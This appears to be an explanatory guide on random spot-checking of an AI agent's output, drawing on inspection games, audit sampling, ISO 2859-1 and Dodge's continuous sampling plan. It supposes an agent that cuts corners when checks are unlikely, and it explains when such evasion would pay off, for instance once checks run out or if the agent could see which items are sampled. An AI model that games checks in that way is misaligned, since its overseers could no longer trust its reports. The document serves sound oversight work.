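An agent no longer gains, on average, from cutting a corner once qd reaches g/(g + b), where q is the share of work checked, d is the chance that a check catches the cut corner, g is the agent's gain if it isn't caught, and b is its loss if it is. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%, so a reviewer who catches half of the cut corners in the work they check has to check 20% of the work.

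For an employee, b might be the loss of a job. For an agent, b is above zero only if findings affect something its training has made it pursue, such as a reward. If nothing happens after a problem is found, b is zero, and detection would have to be certain to remove the gain. The model also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, which are just as common whether or not anyone is going to check.

The timing of random checks also matters. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. Cheating is safe once the inspections run out, so the inspector has to keep their timing unpredictable. For the same reason, a reviewer with a weekly budget should not use every random check on Monday's runs.

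The agent can know each item's probability of selection without doing much damage, as long as every item has a real chance of being selected. But it must not know which items are selected. The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample after the agent has finished, using software and a review queue that the agent can't read.

### What to do after finding an error

An error found in a random check calls for more than correcting that item. PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each misstatement, to project the sample's errors to the population it came from, and to revise their risk assessments if there are more errors than expected. In its example, a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, which projects to $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors found in items that were all examined rather than sampled, and compares the total with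 the tolerable amount.

When a sampled item from agent work is wrong, the reviewer should first look for the cause, because one cause often affects many items. If a figure has the wrong unit, for example, the reviewer should find the step in the run that introduced the error, then have software list every other figure that uses the same file, column or function. Checks on those figures are targeted, so they shouldn't be counted in the random sample. After the agent has fixed the fault and rerun the work, the reviewer needs a new sample, because the old one was drawn from figures that the rerun replaced.

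If there is no common cause, the reviewer can widen the sample. Showing that the error rate is "under 5%" takes 59 items if none are wrong, or 93 if one error is allowed. However, checking another 34 items whenever the first 59 contain one error gives the work a second chance to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly accepting the work from 5% to about 7.5%. The reviewer can avoid this by planning both stages in advance. In one such plan, the reviewer checks 70 items and accepts the work if all are correct. If exactly one is wrong, the reviewer checks 30 more and accepts the work only if those 30 are all correct. This keeps the risk just under 5%, assuming the reviewer catches every error.

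Factories have used such plans for about a century under the name of acceptance sampling. An inspector checks a few items from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the lot according to the number of defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1 adds rules for changing how strict the inspection is:

- If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, inspection becomes tighter.
- After five lots in a row pass the tighter inspection, it returns to normal.
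- If five lots in total fail while the tighter inspection is in force, the inspector stops accepting lots until the supplier has fixed the process.
- After a long series of passes, and only if production is steady, the inspector may check less.

A week of an agent's reports could serve as a lot. Reduced checking should end the day the model changes, even if no errors have appeared, because production is no longer steady. Written rules also protect the reviewer from pressure to relax the checks when work piles up.

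Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a simpler rule for a continuous stream of items in 1943. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are correct, then checks only a random fraction. After finding an error, the inspector goes back to checking everything. The table shows the long-run result if the inspector checks one item in ten after 20 correct in a row and corrects every error found.

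| Agent's error rate | Share checked, reviewer catches every error | Errors left | Share checked, reviewer catches half | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.9% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 14% | 1.7% | 12% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 48% | 5.2% | 24% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 91% | 1.9% | 48% | 15.2% |

With a perfect reviewer, the rule moves checking time to the agent that needs it, and the errors left never exceed about 5%. A reviewer who catches half the errors will too often see 20 items in a row that look correct, and so relax too early. At a 20% error rate, this reviewer would check almost half the items, and about 15% of the released items would still have errors. The team therefore needs the ISO 2859-1 rule that stops the work until somebody has repaired the agent. Dodge's calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so the 20 items should come from different agent runs.
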